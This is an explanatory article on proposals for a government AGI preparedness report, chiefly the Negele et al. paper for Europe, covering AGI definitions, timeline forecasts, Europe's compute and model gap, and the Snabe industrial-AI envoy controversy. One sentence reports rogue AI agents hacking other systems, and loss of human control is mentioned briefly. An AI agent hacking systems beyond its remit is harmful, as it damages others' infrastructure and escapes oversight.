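# Government preparedness reports for transformative AI: the case for them and how earlier reports were used

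## What is a government preparedness report on transformative AI?

A government preparedness report on transformative AI is a one-off study that a government, or a supranational body such as the European Commission, orders to find out how it should prepare for AI with effects on the scale of an industrial revolution. It covers several policy fields and ends in recommendations. The fullest proposal for one is *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, by Negele, Juijn and colleagues, which the research institute RAND Europe and the think tank Centre for Future Generations published in December 2025. The paper recommends that the President of the European Commission order an "AGI Preparedness Report", similar to the 2024 report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank.

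Governments have ordered comparable reports before, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, embryo research and pandemics. Some led to laws, but others had little effect, so the case for a new one depends on both that record and the features specific to AI.

### AGI, transformative AI and frontier AI

Negele and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do most economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people can. Many other definitions are in use. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which arguably includes physical labour because it isn't limited to cognitive work. Google DeepMind defines levels of AGI based on how general a system is and what share of people it outperforms. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed comparing AI with a well-educated adult, using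 a psychological theory that divides human cognition into separate abilities.

Behind the wording lies a disagreement about which kind of work matters most. Negele and colleagues sort the candidates into four milestones:

- AI matches people at AI research. Progress could then feed on itself, because each generation of models would help to build the next.
- AI matches people at the non-physical parts of science in general. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks this could squeeze years of discovery into months.
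- AI matches people at cognitive work across the economy, including jobs that depend on know-how nobody has written down.
- AI matches people at all work, physical work included.

They think AI could pass the milestones in roughly this order, because it advances fastest where data is plentiful and success is easy to check. If so, people looking at the same system could disagree for years about whether AGI had arrived. The choice of milestone also matters for planning. A finance ministry worried about income tax needs to know when AI could do most office work. A security service may care more about when AI can do AI research, since capabilities could then jump before anyone in government noticed.

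Transformative AI is AI whose effects on the economy, security or society would be comparable to those of an industrial revolution, whether or not it counts as AGI. Some researchers prefer this term because it avoids the argument over what general intelligence is. Estimates of the size of the effects vary enormously. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add between 1.1 and 1.6 per cent to GDP over ten years, while others expect growth of well over 10 per cent a year. Much depends on whether organisations and institutions slow AI down as they have slowed earlier technologies. AI that automated science but not ordinary office work could be transformative without being AGI, and AGI could change little for some years if firms and regulators were slow to adopt it.

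Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. The main difficulty with the term is that it refers to different systems every year. OpenAI's GPT-3 was at the frontier in 2020, and it struggled to multiply three-digit numbers. A smaller difficulty is that people can disagree about how far behind the leader a system can be and still count.

### What sets a preparedness report apart

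A government preparedness report is an officially commissioned report with a fixed deadline that covers several policy fields and names the institution that should carry out each recommendation. The official commission means that the report is addressed to someone with the power to act. The deadline matters because the subject changes so fast; Negele and colleagues suggest six months. The report covers several fields because AGI would affect tax, defence, labour and foreign policy together, and a choice in one field limits the choices in another. Naming the responsible institutions lets outsiders check later who did what.

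By this test, the European proposal is not itself a preparedness report. Nobody in government commissioned it, and it leaves the detailed policy recommendations to the report it proposes. *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe*, by the Centre for Future Generations, recommends twenty policies that perform well in five different scenarios, but it is not a preparedness report either, because nobody in government commissioned it.

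Governments already produce several similar documents. The closest on the technical side is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by Yoshua Bengio and 91 other authors. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed, with full discretion over the content. It gives policymakers a shared scientific account of what general-purpose AI can do and the risks at the frontier. It makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes on its page about the report, *International AI safety report 2026* (updated June 2026). It also isn't written for any particular country, so a government can learn from it that a risk is real but not which ministry should deal with it.

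The EU's Strategic Foresight Report looks further ahead and covers more subjects. The European Commission has published these reports since 2020 and uses foresight to test whether policies would hold up under very different futures. The 2025 edition, which the Commission called transitional, describes frontier AI as advancing faster than any earlier technology and treats Europe's dependence on a few foreign cloud providers as a strategic risk, according to CADE's *The EU's 2025 Strategic Foresight Report*, a summary from a civil-society project on digital policy. Foresight reports usually don't give instructions. Negele and colleagues note that they tend to keep options open, whereas a preparedness report would set out trade-offs and specify who should take each action and by when.

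The EU's Strategic Compass for Security and Defence, by contrast, is a defence strategy meant to guide action. It covers crisis management, military capabilities, the defence industry and partnerships, but it does not treat AGI as a distinct challenge and contains little on what would happen to jobs or tax revenue.

A national risk register, such as the one the British government publishes, lists emergencies that could strike the country and rates each for likelihood and damage. This is useful for comparing a flood with a cyberattack, but much less useful for AGI, because AGI could change many of the entries at once and experts' estimates of its likelihood within a couple of years range from remote to better than even. A register also leaves out benefits, and a government has to plan for the benefits of AGI as well as the dangers.

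An emergency response plan sets out who takes charge, who informs whom and which powers apply once a crisis has begun. It does not cover what a government should build or whom it should hire in the years before. A preparedness report might well recommend such a plan. Negele and colleagues ask what contingency plan Europe would need if AGI came very quickly, and which events should trigger faster decision-making. Their examples include models that work through month-long tasks on their own and evidence of widespread labour market disruption.

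Much of this comparison, at least for the three international documents, comes from people who want a new report. The Commission could instead add a chapter on AGI to its next foresight report and assign the tasks there, since nothing in the format prevents it. But it would have to give the report's writers a mandate to recommend costly or unpopular measures, and the result would then be close to a preparedness report under another name.

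### When forecasters expect AGI

Recent forecasts put very capable AI anywhere from 2027 to well past the middle of the century, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they date different milestones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is at the early end. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) is at the late end. It reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction).

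| Forecast | Milestone | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
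| Negele and colleagues, December 2025 | AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work | Plausibly 2030–2040, "or even earlier" |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Median 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |

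In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the AI Futures Project's forecasters had hardly moved their timelines. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest date, gave only a 50 per cent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The group soon changed its mind, and its biggest reason was a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported METR's estimate that the company's models' scores on an internal index of tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which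 fits the forecasters' own estimate that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

The forecast relies heavily on one study. When METR tried other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 there would be almost no change to explain. The 80 per cent is a subjective guess. METR also thinks that growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain the change, but it removed the evidence for this from the public version. The forecast does not depend only on METR, though. Extrapolating from AI company staff's reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in mid-2028, and several other simple methods give late 2027.

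The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80 per cent likely. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, and about 20 per cent by 2039. The question was also demanding, because more than half of the panel would have to agree that the milestone had been reached in every mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote defines the milestone even more strictly, in terms of top human performance, so the panellists may not all have had the same definition in mind.

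The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and parts of its forecast looked outdated within weeks. Experts and superforecasters gave median forecasts of about three and a half hours for the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI could finish with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a model at three hours and six minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts, including Todd's own, and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd reports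 that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

These forecasting errors were mostly about benchmarks and mathematics, but the panel's AGI question covers every kind of desk job. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A planner has good reason to lean toward a date earlier than 2050, but this record doesn't show how much earlier.

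Negele and colleagues arrived at the European window of 2030 to 2040 by reviewing the literature up to November 2025, rather than by running a poll or building a new model. That literature included a 2023 review by the research group Epoch AI, in which formal models gave about an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030 and judgement-based forecasts gave about 25 per cent. Negele and colleagues then looked for a bottleneck in data, compute or algorithms that would make AGI implausible soon, and found none that was clear and robust. They do not claim that AGI is likely by any particular date, and they acknowledge an argument in the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report that AGI may need several conceptual breakthroughs, which could take a long time.

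### Planning without an agreed date

Governments cannot wait for forecasters to agree, because they commit money and write rules years ahead. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told a budget conference in 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050, and that the Commission now expected this in 2026. The next EU budget covers 2028 to 2034. The EU has to divide up that money without knowing whether AI will outdo the best human researchers before 2028, as the AI Futures Project forecasts, or professionals will keep their edge until long after 2034, as the panel's median forecast suggests.

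AI has already caused some problems before AGI. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) lists rogue AI agents that hacked other systems among the recent shocks to the Union, along with drought, wildfires and energy prices.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, on thin evidence, they may choose measures that do not work, but if they wait for better evidence, they may find themselves unprepared. Negele and colleagues argue that wrongly expecting transformative AI to arrive late is worse than wrongly expecting it early, because capacity built for an early arrival stays useful if progress slows, while a government that planned for a late arrival would be dangerously exposed if it came early.

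This is convincing for some preparations and much less so for others. Officials who can test frontier models and explain the results to ministers are worth having whether AGI comes soon or late. Spending hundreds of billions of euros on datacentres and power supply is harder to justify, and the same paper warns that it could prove wasteful if the technology changes direction. The paper leaves it to the future report to work out how Europe could avoid wasting resources on premature preparation if AGI does not come quickly.

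## What would the proposed European report ask, and who would write it?

Negele and colleagues leave the question of premature spending, and about thirty other groups of questions, to the report they propose. They want a study before large commitments because mistakes would be expensive, AGI would affect many policy fields at once, and the technical details matter. In their paper they judge how ready Europe is, list what the fuller study should find out, and describe how the Commission President should organise it.

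Seven of the eleven authors work at RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology or at the Centre for Future Generations, and the other four at universities and research institutes in Britain, Germany and the United States. The two organisations started the project themselves and paid for it from operating income and philanthropic gifts. Between July and November 2025 the authors reviewed about 300 articles, working papers, government reports and industry analyses, stopping when further searching added little. This was a narrative review, which means they chose sources by judgement. A systematic review would have fixed the search and selection rules in advance so that someone else could repeat the work.

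That's a reasonable way to survey a field that changes every month, but the core review covers only publications in English, and much of what the French, German and Polish governments have planned for AI probably exists only in their own languages. A few claims also rest on sources that outsiders can't check, such as an estimate of British staff numbers from someone in the British government.

### How ready the authors found Europe

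Negele and colleagues test preparedness in three ways, each tied to a way in which Europe could fail:

- **Strategic awareness** is a government's ability to follow frontier AI and understand what it means for policy. Without it, Europe might miss the point at which AI crosses an important threshold, or build the wrong infrastructure.
- **Competitive position and leverage** covers the resources to develop or obtain frontier AI, and the means to bargain with whoever controls it. Without these, Europe might see what was coming and be unable to act.
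- **Robustness of current strategies** means clear goals, enough money, coordination between institutions and the ability to change course quickly. Without it, separate efforts would pull apart and nobody would settle the trade-offs.

The paper's benchmark for strategic awareness is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 that studies and tests frontier models. It began with £100 million (about €113 million), and the government pledged another £240 million in 2025. Exemptions from the usual civil service rules on hiring and pay helped it recruit leading researchers within three months. The EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, began with €46 million. Unlike other such bodies, it has the legal power to gather information from frontier AI companies, but it can't work on defence or national security, and its pay scales and hiring procedures make it slow to recruit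 technical staff. France has grouped existing institutes under one name, INESIA, with a mandate that includes national security. Germany has AI units in several ministries but no equivalent institute.

This test probably yields the most useful finding of the three, because the remedy takes few resources. Negele and colleagues think Europe has the experts and mainly lacks the political will to bring them into government. The size of the gap is less clear, because they estimate that at least 300 full-time staff work on strategic awareness and AI policy in the British institute and its parent ministry, but give no comparable figure for Brussels, Paris or Berlin.

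Competitive position takes up almost three-quarters of the assessment. In late 2025 the best European models, made by the French company Mistral, were 6 to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese ones. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, Mistral's most advanced model scored 75.3 per cent, compared with 85.1 per cent for DeepSeek's V3.1 and 88 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus. The commercial gap was huge, even though the technical lag was only months. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $10 billion by June 2025, while Mistral expected $60 million for the whole year.

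The estimate of the lag in months is uncertain. The same paper cites industry analysts who put Chinese models 3 to 6 months behind American ones. Epoch AI, using its own index of model capability, found that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023 and has never been less than four. If the analysts underestimated China's lag, the estimate for Europe may also be too low.

Europe also produces very few leading models. Negele and colleagues count three notable ones in 2024, against 40 from the US and 15 from China. They leave out Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company. For 2025, 凤凰网's *欧盟工业AI蓝图* (2026) gives two for Europe (including Britain), 59 for the US and 35 for China. The 2025 figures come from an industrial AI blueprint that the EU's special envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, presented to the Commission on 30 November 2026 (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18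 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026).

The compute figure rests on weak data, though later estimates agree with it. The paper gives the EU nearly 5 per cent of the world's AI computing performance, the US about 75 per cent and China 14 per cent. The dataset behind these shares covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers and captures government machines better than private ones, as the authors acknowledge. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe and AI, puts Europe's share in 2026 at roughly 5 per cent. That estimate includes Norway and the UK, so it implies less than 5 per cent for the EU alone. B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026) reported that Snabe's blueprint puts Europe's share under 5 per cent and recommends raising it to 15 per cent by 2030.

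Building more datacentres won't necessarily raise Europe's share of world capacity. Europe 2031 forecasts that European capacity will grow about tenfold, from 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 gigawatts by 2031. Europe's share would reach 8 per cent in 2028 but fall back to slightly above 5 per cent in 2031, because other regions are building too. The forecast assumes that companies finish most of the datacentres they have announced, which may be optimistic, but it also leaves out unannounced projects.

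EU start-ups attracted around 6 per cent of the world's venture capital for AI in the first half of 2024, according to Negele and colleagues. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* gives the same share for 2025, when EU firms raised $15.8 billion out of $258.7 billion. US firms raised about 75 per cent. Chinese firms raised only 5 per cent, even though China is far ahead of the EU in models and compute. Venture capital is therefore a poor guide to who can build frontier AI, at least where other kinds of investor pay for much of the work. British firms raised another 5 per cent, so Europe's share rises to 11 per cent if Britain is included.

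Europe looks no stronger on other inputs. Industrial electricity in the EU cost 158 per cent more than in the US in 2023, approval for a new datacentre takes about four years on average, and only about 8 per cent of the world's top AI researchers worked in continental Europe in 2022. The evidence on firms' use of AI is more mixed. In one survey, 80 per cent of organisations in Europe used it somewhere in the business, compared with 82 per cent in North America. Anthropic's figures put the US clearly ahead of France and Germany, but they cover only its own products.

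Europe has two main sources of leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and the EU's single market accounts for about 17 per cent of world GDP. Negele and colleagues rate both as limited. ASML depends on American technology and staff, so Washington could retaliate through its own export rules. National governments hold most of the power over export controls, which makes quick joint action hard. Allies aren't guaranteed access to American chips. The Biden administration drew up rules, since revoked, that would have capped chip exports to 18 EU member states.

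The authors find that current strategies are increasingly ambitious but still too small in scale. The EU's InvestAI programme aims to mobilise €200 billion, but only about €7 billion of that is new public money. Five planned "gigafactories" would together hold about 500,000 advanced chips, while OpenAI alone expected to have well over a million by the end of 2025. Responsibility is spread across several Commission departments and the member states, and tax and budget decisions need unanimity. Hungary, for example, vetoed an €18 billion aid package for Ukraine and forced the EU to improvise other financing. This test relies more on the authors' reading of policy documents than the other two do, and they accept that enforcement and delivery may matter as much as the strategies' content.

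Negele and colleagues present clear evidence that Europe is well behind the US and China in making frontier AI. The evidence gives weaker support to their broader conclusion that Europe is not adequately prepared, because none of the tests has a pass mark and most of the numbers compare Europe with its rivals, not with what it would need to cope with AGI. Whether a country has datacentres or hosts the world's best AI company does not determine whether its tax system, unemployment scheme and cyber defence agency would cope.

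### Economic benefit and sovereignty

The report would first address how Europe can gain economically from AGI without depending so heavily on foreign suppliers that they could coerce it. The answer depends mostly on which uses of AI need full European control. Negele and colleagues suggest three tiers. Military, intelligence and critical infrastructure uses would probably need systems that Europe controls completely. Europe could accept foreign systems with guarantees of continued supply for less sensitive uses, and buy systems on ordinary commercial terms for everything else.

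The cost depends on what the top tier includes. If it covers only intelligence agencies and the armed forces, Europe might get by with a few physically isolated datacentres. Adding hospitals, banks and power grids would require far more compute, and perhaps European frontier models. The report would also have to define what counts as a guarantee. A contract gives little protection if a foreign government can order the supplier to break it, so the proposal calls for technical and political assurances as well as legal ones.

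The paper leaves open whether Europe should build frontier models and, if so, how close to the frontier it should aim. Europe could back national champions, join a coalition with countries such as the UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea, or seek a place in an American-led project. The cost is very uncertain. One estimate in the paper is that the largest training runs will each cost more than $1 billion by 2027, with costs growing 2.4-fold a year. If that growth continued, a run would cost roughly $14 billion in 2030. The paper also cites projections of hundreds of billions of dollars for a single run by 2030. The lower estimate excludes the cost of building datacentres, which may explain part of the difference. A government can't decide whether to build frontier models without knowing which figure is more accurate.

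Open-weight models offer a cheaper route. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run them, and no foreign government can switch off a copy already in a European datacentre. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. Mistral was 6 to 12 months behind in late 2025, so a government that downloaded a foreign model might well get a better system than one that bought European. The two lags were measured differently, so the comparison is rough. But a developer can stop publishing new models at any time. Negele and colleagues ask under what conditions Europe could rely on open weights and what limits it should set on Chinese providers. It would make sense to answer these questions together, since DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish many of the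 strongest open models.

Even a downloaded model needs somewhere to run, so the proposed report would also cover how many datacentres Europe needs, where they should go and who should own them. Negele has since returned to this subject in *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), which looks at training one model across several sites, known as distributed training. This could suit Europe, where bottlenecks between national grids make it hard to power one enormous cluster. The paper recommends a portfolio of pre-approved sites, faster permits and grid connections, and clear rules on moving training data between member states. It also recommends that the EU AI Office monitor the technique's progress.

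Negele and colleagues think the most urgent supply risk may be US restrictions on exports of advanced chips. The report would have to consider whether Europe could use ASML as leverage to keep chips flowing, and when such a threat would deter Washington or only escalate the dispute. Publishing the analysis would show Washington how far Europe was willing to go, so some of it would probably have to stay classified.

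### Institutions and societies under rapid change

EU legislation often takes years, and frontier AI can change within months, so the report would have to define triggers for faster decision-making. Negele and colleagues suggest triggers based on what AI can do and on how it has already affected society. Their examples include month-long autonomous work, labour market disruption, and credible evidence that a model could help cause a catastrophe.

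A capability trigger gives the earliest warning, but it might go off when a system is impressive in tests and hardly anyone uses it. Labour market data show real harm, but they arrive after people have lost their jobs, and a recession can look much like automation in the first few quarters. A sensible design would probably use capability triggers to start preparations and reserve emergency powers for evidence of harm. Someone in government has to take the measurements for both, which is another reason to give the EU AI Office more technical staff.

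It's harder to say what should happen once a trigger goes off. Faster procedures give parliaments and courts less time, and in the EU they may also remove member states' vetoes. The proposal calls for the report to design a faster process that preserves democratic accountability. It also raises the question of how governments should use AGI in their own decisions, partly because other governments may use it to negotiate and companies may use it to file lawsuits in bulk.

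The most consequential social question is how to pay for the state if income from labour shrinks. European countries raise much of their revenue from wages, through income tax and social contributions. If an AI system takes over an office job in Lyon, France loses the tax on that salary. Part of the saving becomes profit for the employer, which France can tax at a different rate, and part becomes fees for the AI company, which is probably American. Output could rise while French revenue fell and more people needed unemployment benefits. Negele and colleagues ask how governments could turn growth from AGI into public revenue instead of concentrated private wealth, and how they should support and retrain people who lose their jobs.

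The report could compare taxes on profits, capital or the use of AI, but any of these it proposed at EU level would need the unanimous agreement of member states. The authors also ask how Europe can preserve democratic checks and balances if citizens' labour becomes less central to the economy. Workers can strike and taxpayers can withhold support, and a government that no longer depended on either might have less reason to listen to them.

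Security has the longest set of questions in this part. The report would examine how the AI Act can stay enforceable as models improve, and what armies, police forces, cybersecurity agencies and pandemic bodies would need in an AGI crisis. It would also identify defensive technologies worth funding, such as better detection of dangerous pathogens and AI that protects critical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

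### International stability

The US and China can shape the rules for AGI directly because they host the leading companies. Negele and colleagues ask how Europe can influence those rules from outside. Europe could apply pressure through trade agreements, public procurement or control over chip-making equipment. It could also supply something both countries need. For example, if the US and China agreed to limit certain kinds of training, each would want proof that the other was complying, and Europe could develop hardware that provides it. This second approach carries less risk of retaliation, but it's useful only if both countries want an agreement.

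The report would also have to say what kind of international order Europe wants. The proposal mentions five options: a market-led model, a global pause once AI passes defined risk thresholds, support for an American bid for dominance, a single international AGI project, and a system of many developers under a global regulator. Europe can't pursue all of these. For example, it can hardly back American dominance and also present itself in Beijing as a neutral broker. Member states disagree about how closely to work with the US, so this may be the hardest part of the report to agree on, and its writers would be tempted to leave it vague.

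Some cooperation could begin before that choice is made. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has since proposed bilateral programmes on climate, health and agriculture, in which Europe would host trusted infrastructure and set safety standards. These programmes could build useful relationships, but they would do little to settle who controls the most capable systems.

### What the questions leave out

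The list is more balanced than the assessment before it. Three of its nine headings concern sovereignty and supply, four concern institutions and society, and two concern international order. But jobs, taxes and the political position of citizens share a single heading, and none of the three preparedness tests measures how much revenue each country raises from taxes on wages or how many people its welfare system could support at once. The report's team would have to start almost from nothing on Europe's welfare states, although it could draw on a detailed account of Europe's datacentres.

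Surprisingly, the economic side also lacks a heading on how ordinary firms would adopt AGI, even though the paper cites research suggesting that spreading a technology through the economy can matter more than inventing it. The questions under economic benefit are about control, infrastructure and inputs. The question closest to adoption is how Europe can capture productivity gains while supporting displaced workers. A country would gain little from securing access to every frontier model if its companies barely used them, so a commission that took up the proposal should add a heading on adoption.

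*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which a group of experts wrote in a personal capacity, lists important subjects it had no room to cover, including education, child safety, the environment, military AI, the information ecosystem, the distribution of gains and the health of democracy. Negele and colleagues cover the last three at least in part and ask about military preparedness. They say little about education beyond retraining adults, and none of their questions addresses child safety or the environmental impact of the datacentres they discuss at length. They also treat loss of human control over AI only briefly. They give it as an example of an emergency and ask which safety technologies Europe should foster, but it has no heading of its own.

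The proposal makes some assumptions. Asking how Europe can benefit "while remaining sovereign" treats sovereignty as a condition, when a report might find that some of it is worth giving up. The proposal does acknowledge that access and sovereignty are in tension, and its three tiers would let Europe choose dependence in some areas. It also treats Europe as one actor, although France, which has its own model developer and nuclear power, has different interests from a small state with neither. The report would concentrate on AGI arriving within the next decade, and only one proposed question, about how to avoid waste, covers the possibility that it arrives late.

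*A Br(AI)ghter Future for the EU* (Polish Institute of International Affairs, 2026) makes the deeper objection that the EU's existing AI strategy largely copies the American model, with its emphasis on computing infrastructure and AGI, despite talk of European values. The criticism isn't aimed at the proposed report, but it partly applies, since an assessment that ranks Europe by chips, capital and benchmark scores makes catching up look like the natural goal. The report's questions are open enough to allow the answer that Europe doesn't need frontier models and should invest in other technologies that would make Europe hard to do without. Whether the report would seriously consider that answer depends largely on who writes it.

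### Who would write it, and how

Negele and colleagues want one lead author with "the highest political standing" and strong technical credibility. Political standing would get the author meetings with heads of government and chief executives, and would make the findings harder to ignore. Technical credibility matters because the right policy can depend on technical details. For instance, if most progress came from running models for longer rather than training larger ones, rules based on the size of a training run would be much less effective.

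Very few people have both qualities. Draghi, the model for the role, had both because his report was about economics, his own field as a former central banker. No former European head of government has a comparable record in AI, and no leading AI researcher has governed a country. The Commission might have to pair a senior politician with a chief scientist. That would be workable, but the report would lose some of the authority that comes from having a single author, and the two might disagree on the points where governments most wanted a clear answer.

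The lead author would report directly to the Commission President and be free to reach uncomfortable conclusions. This independence is meant to let the report consider measures that would normally seem out of proportion, such as investments of several hundred billion euros or member states giving up some autonomy. It would be limited, however, because the President would choose the author, set the mandate and decide what to do with the result. A former prime minister with no further ambitions could resist pressure over a draft more easily than a serving official, which is another reason for the emphasis on standing.

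Draghi had a team of 11 Commission staff and consulted outside academics. For a report on AGI, Negele and colleagues propose a similarly small group of AI researchers, economists, security experts and lawyers. It would include specialists who currently work at frontier AI companies, because they have knowledge that governments mostly lack. To attract them, the lead author could offer pay competitive with the private sector, possibly several times the normal EU scale.

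It also creates a conflict of interest. Someone who holds shares in an AI company, or expects to go back to one, would help decide whether Europe should buy from it, regulate it or compete with it. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* dealt with this by giving industry experts a consultative role. Its authors could ignore the experts' feedback, and the experts had no vote or veto. A preparedness report could follow the same rule and hire its drafting team from universities and public institutes. The report would lose some inside knowledge, but critics would find it harder to dismiss as the industry's work.

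The six-month deadline is meant to keep the analysis current and leave as much time as possible for carrying out the recommendations. Snabe's experience as envoy supports a short deadline. According to B.T., Snabe had planned a traditional report for March 2027 but delivered a blueprint four months early because AI was moving too fast to wait.

The short schedule will limit consultation. Negele and colleagues want EU institutions, member states, industry, labour, academia, NATO, intelligence services, regulators and civil society to take part. The team would have 26 weeks for about thirty sets of questions, or less than a week for each if it took them one at a time. It would have to drop some and hand others to working groups, which Negele and colleagues allow as long as each working group has a specific task to deliver. Trade unions and civil society groups seem most likely to lose out,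 since they have no place on the proposed team and usually have fewer staff in Brussels than large companies do.

Finally, the lead author would present the report to the European Council, made up of the heads of state or government of the member states, at a dedicated event. The Commission can't order a country to change its defence plans, share intelligence or protect its power grid differently, but national leaders can, so they would need to attend. Negele and colleagues also hope the event would start a parallel diplomatic process, and they want the report to separate what Brussels should coordinate from what national governments should lead. Public endorsements would make it more embarrassing for leaders to do nothing, but wouldn't bind them. By one count, the EU had fully carried out only 11.2 per cent of Draghi's recommendations after a year.

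## Has any government commissioned such a report?

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly commissioned a preparedness report on transformative AI. The European Commission and the US Congress have come closest. The Commission ordered a report that covers many industries but isn't about AGI, and Congress ordered one that is partly about AGI but covers only defence.

A few other documents cover part of the subject. The EU AI Office has published advice from more than 100 experts, China has added AI to its national emergency plan, and a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly has issued a report on AGI. The table compares all five on the defining features of a preparedness report.

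| Document | Who ordered it | Date | What it covers | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU industrial AI blueprint | European Commission | Due March 2027, delivered November 2026 | Six sectors and the technology they need | The Commission and industry |
| EU Expert Forum report | EU AI Office | July 2026 | Competitiveness, sovereignty and security in frontier AI | Still to be settled |
| Pentagon report on advanced AI | US Congress | Due 31 January 2027 | Defence, including the effects of AGI | The Department of Defense |
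| Chinese national emergency plan | Communist Party and State Council | February 2025 | Emergencies of all kinds, including AI security | Government bodies at each level |
| UN report on AGI | Council of Presidents of the General Assembly | 2025 | International governance of AGI | The General Assembly |

### The European Commission's industrial AI envoy

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Danish chairman of the German engineering company Siemens, as its first Special Envoy for Industrial AI. According to *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, his role is to advise President von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president responsible for technology. The Commission also wanted a report from him on industrial AI, which broadly means AI used in factories, hospitals, farms and other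 physical industries.

The mandate was wide and included data centres, chip supply chains, large language models, cloud services and the use of AI in individual sectors. The report was to contain "actionable recommendations" for strengthening Europe's digital sovereignty. Its format, with one prominent outsider reporting to the President, was close to what Negele and colleagues had proposed six months earlier. But the announcement does not mention AGI, tax, unemployment or what to do if AI progress sped up suddenly.

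Snabe's business interests soon caused a dispute. Bertuzzi reported in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* that 41 centre-left members of the European Parliament had asked the Commission to publish the selection procedure, Snabe's declaration of interests and the full conflict-of-interest assessment. They also asked which decisions Snabe would have to stay out of. They argued that one established company can't represent start-ups, workers and consumers. Some lawmakers said that Siemens had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act while Parliament was negotiating it.

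The Commission replied that safeguards were in place. It said that it had assessed possible conflicts before the appointment, and that the post was unpaid and would end on 31 March 2027. Snabe would also suspend his roles on the advisory board of Google Cloud and the board of C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses. The Commission did not consider the Siemens chairmanship a conflict. Its digital spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that the Commission fully supported the AI Act and that the adviser was there "for the other side", meaning innovation.

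Four campaign groups called on the Commission to revoke the appointment. One of them, The Good Lobby (2026), pointed out that suspending a board seat does not remove a shareholding, and that US filings showed Snabe still held more than $4 million of C3.ai stock. Siemens spends at least €3.5 million a year on lobbying in Brussels. The Commission's announcement did not mention that Snabe also sat on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power to data centres, and Temasek, an investment fund with stakes in Nvidia, Amazon, Tencent and Alibaba.

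The campaigners' case seems strongest on Bloom Energy. The mandate particularly emphasised data centres, so Snabe would be advising Europe on building them while holding securities in a company that sells them power. This doesn't show that the advice was biased, since many people with no stake in the industry also want Europe to have more compute. But outsiders can't judge how well the Commission dealt with the problem unless it publishes its assessment. Leaving the post unpaid probably made the problem harder to deal with, because it's difficult to ask someone to give up every outside role without pay. The competitive salaries that Negele and colleagues propose would at least give the Commission grounds to insist on this.

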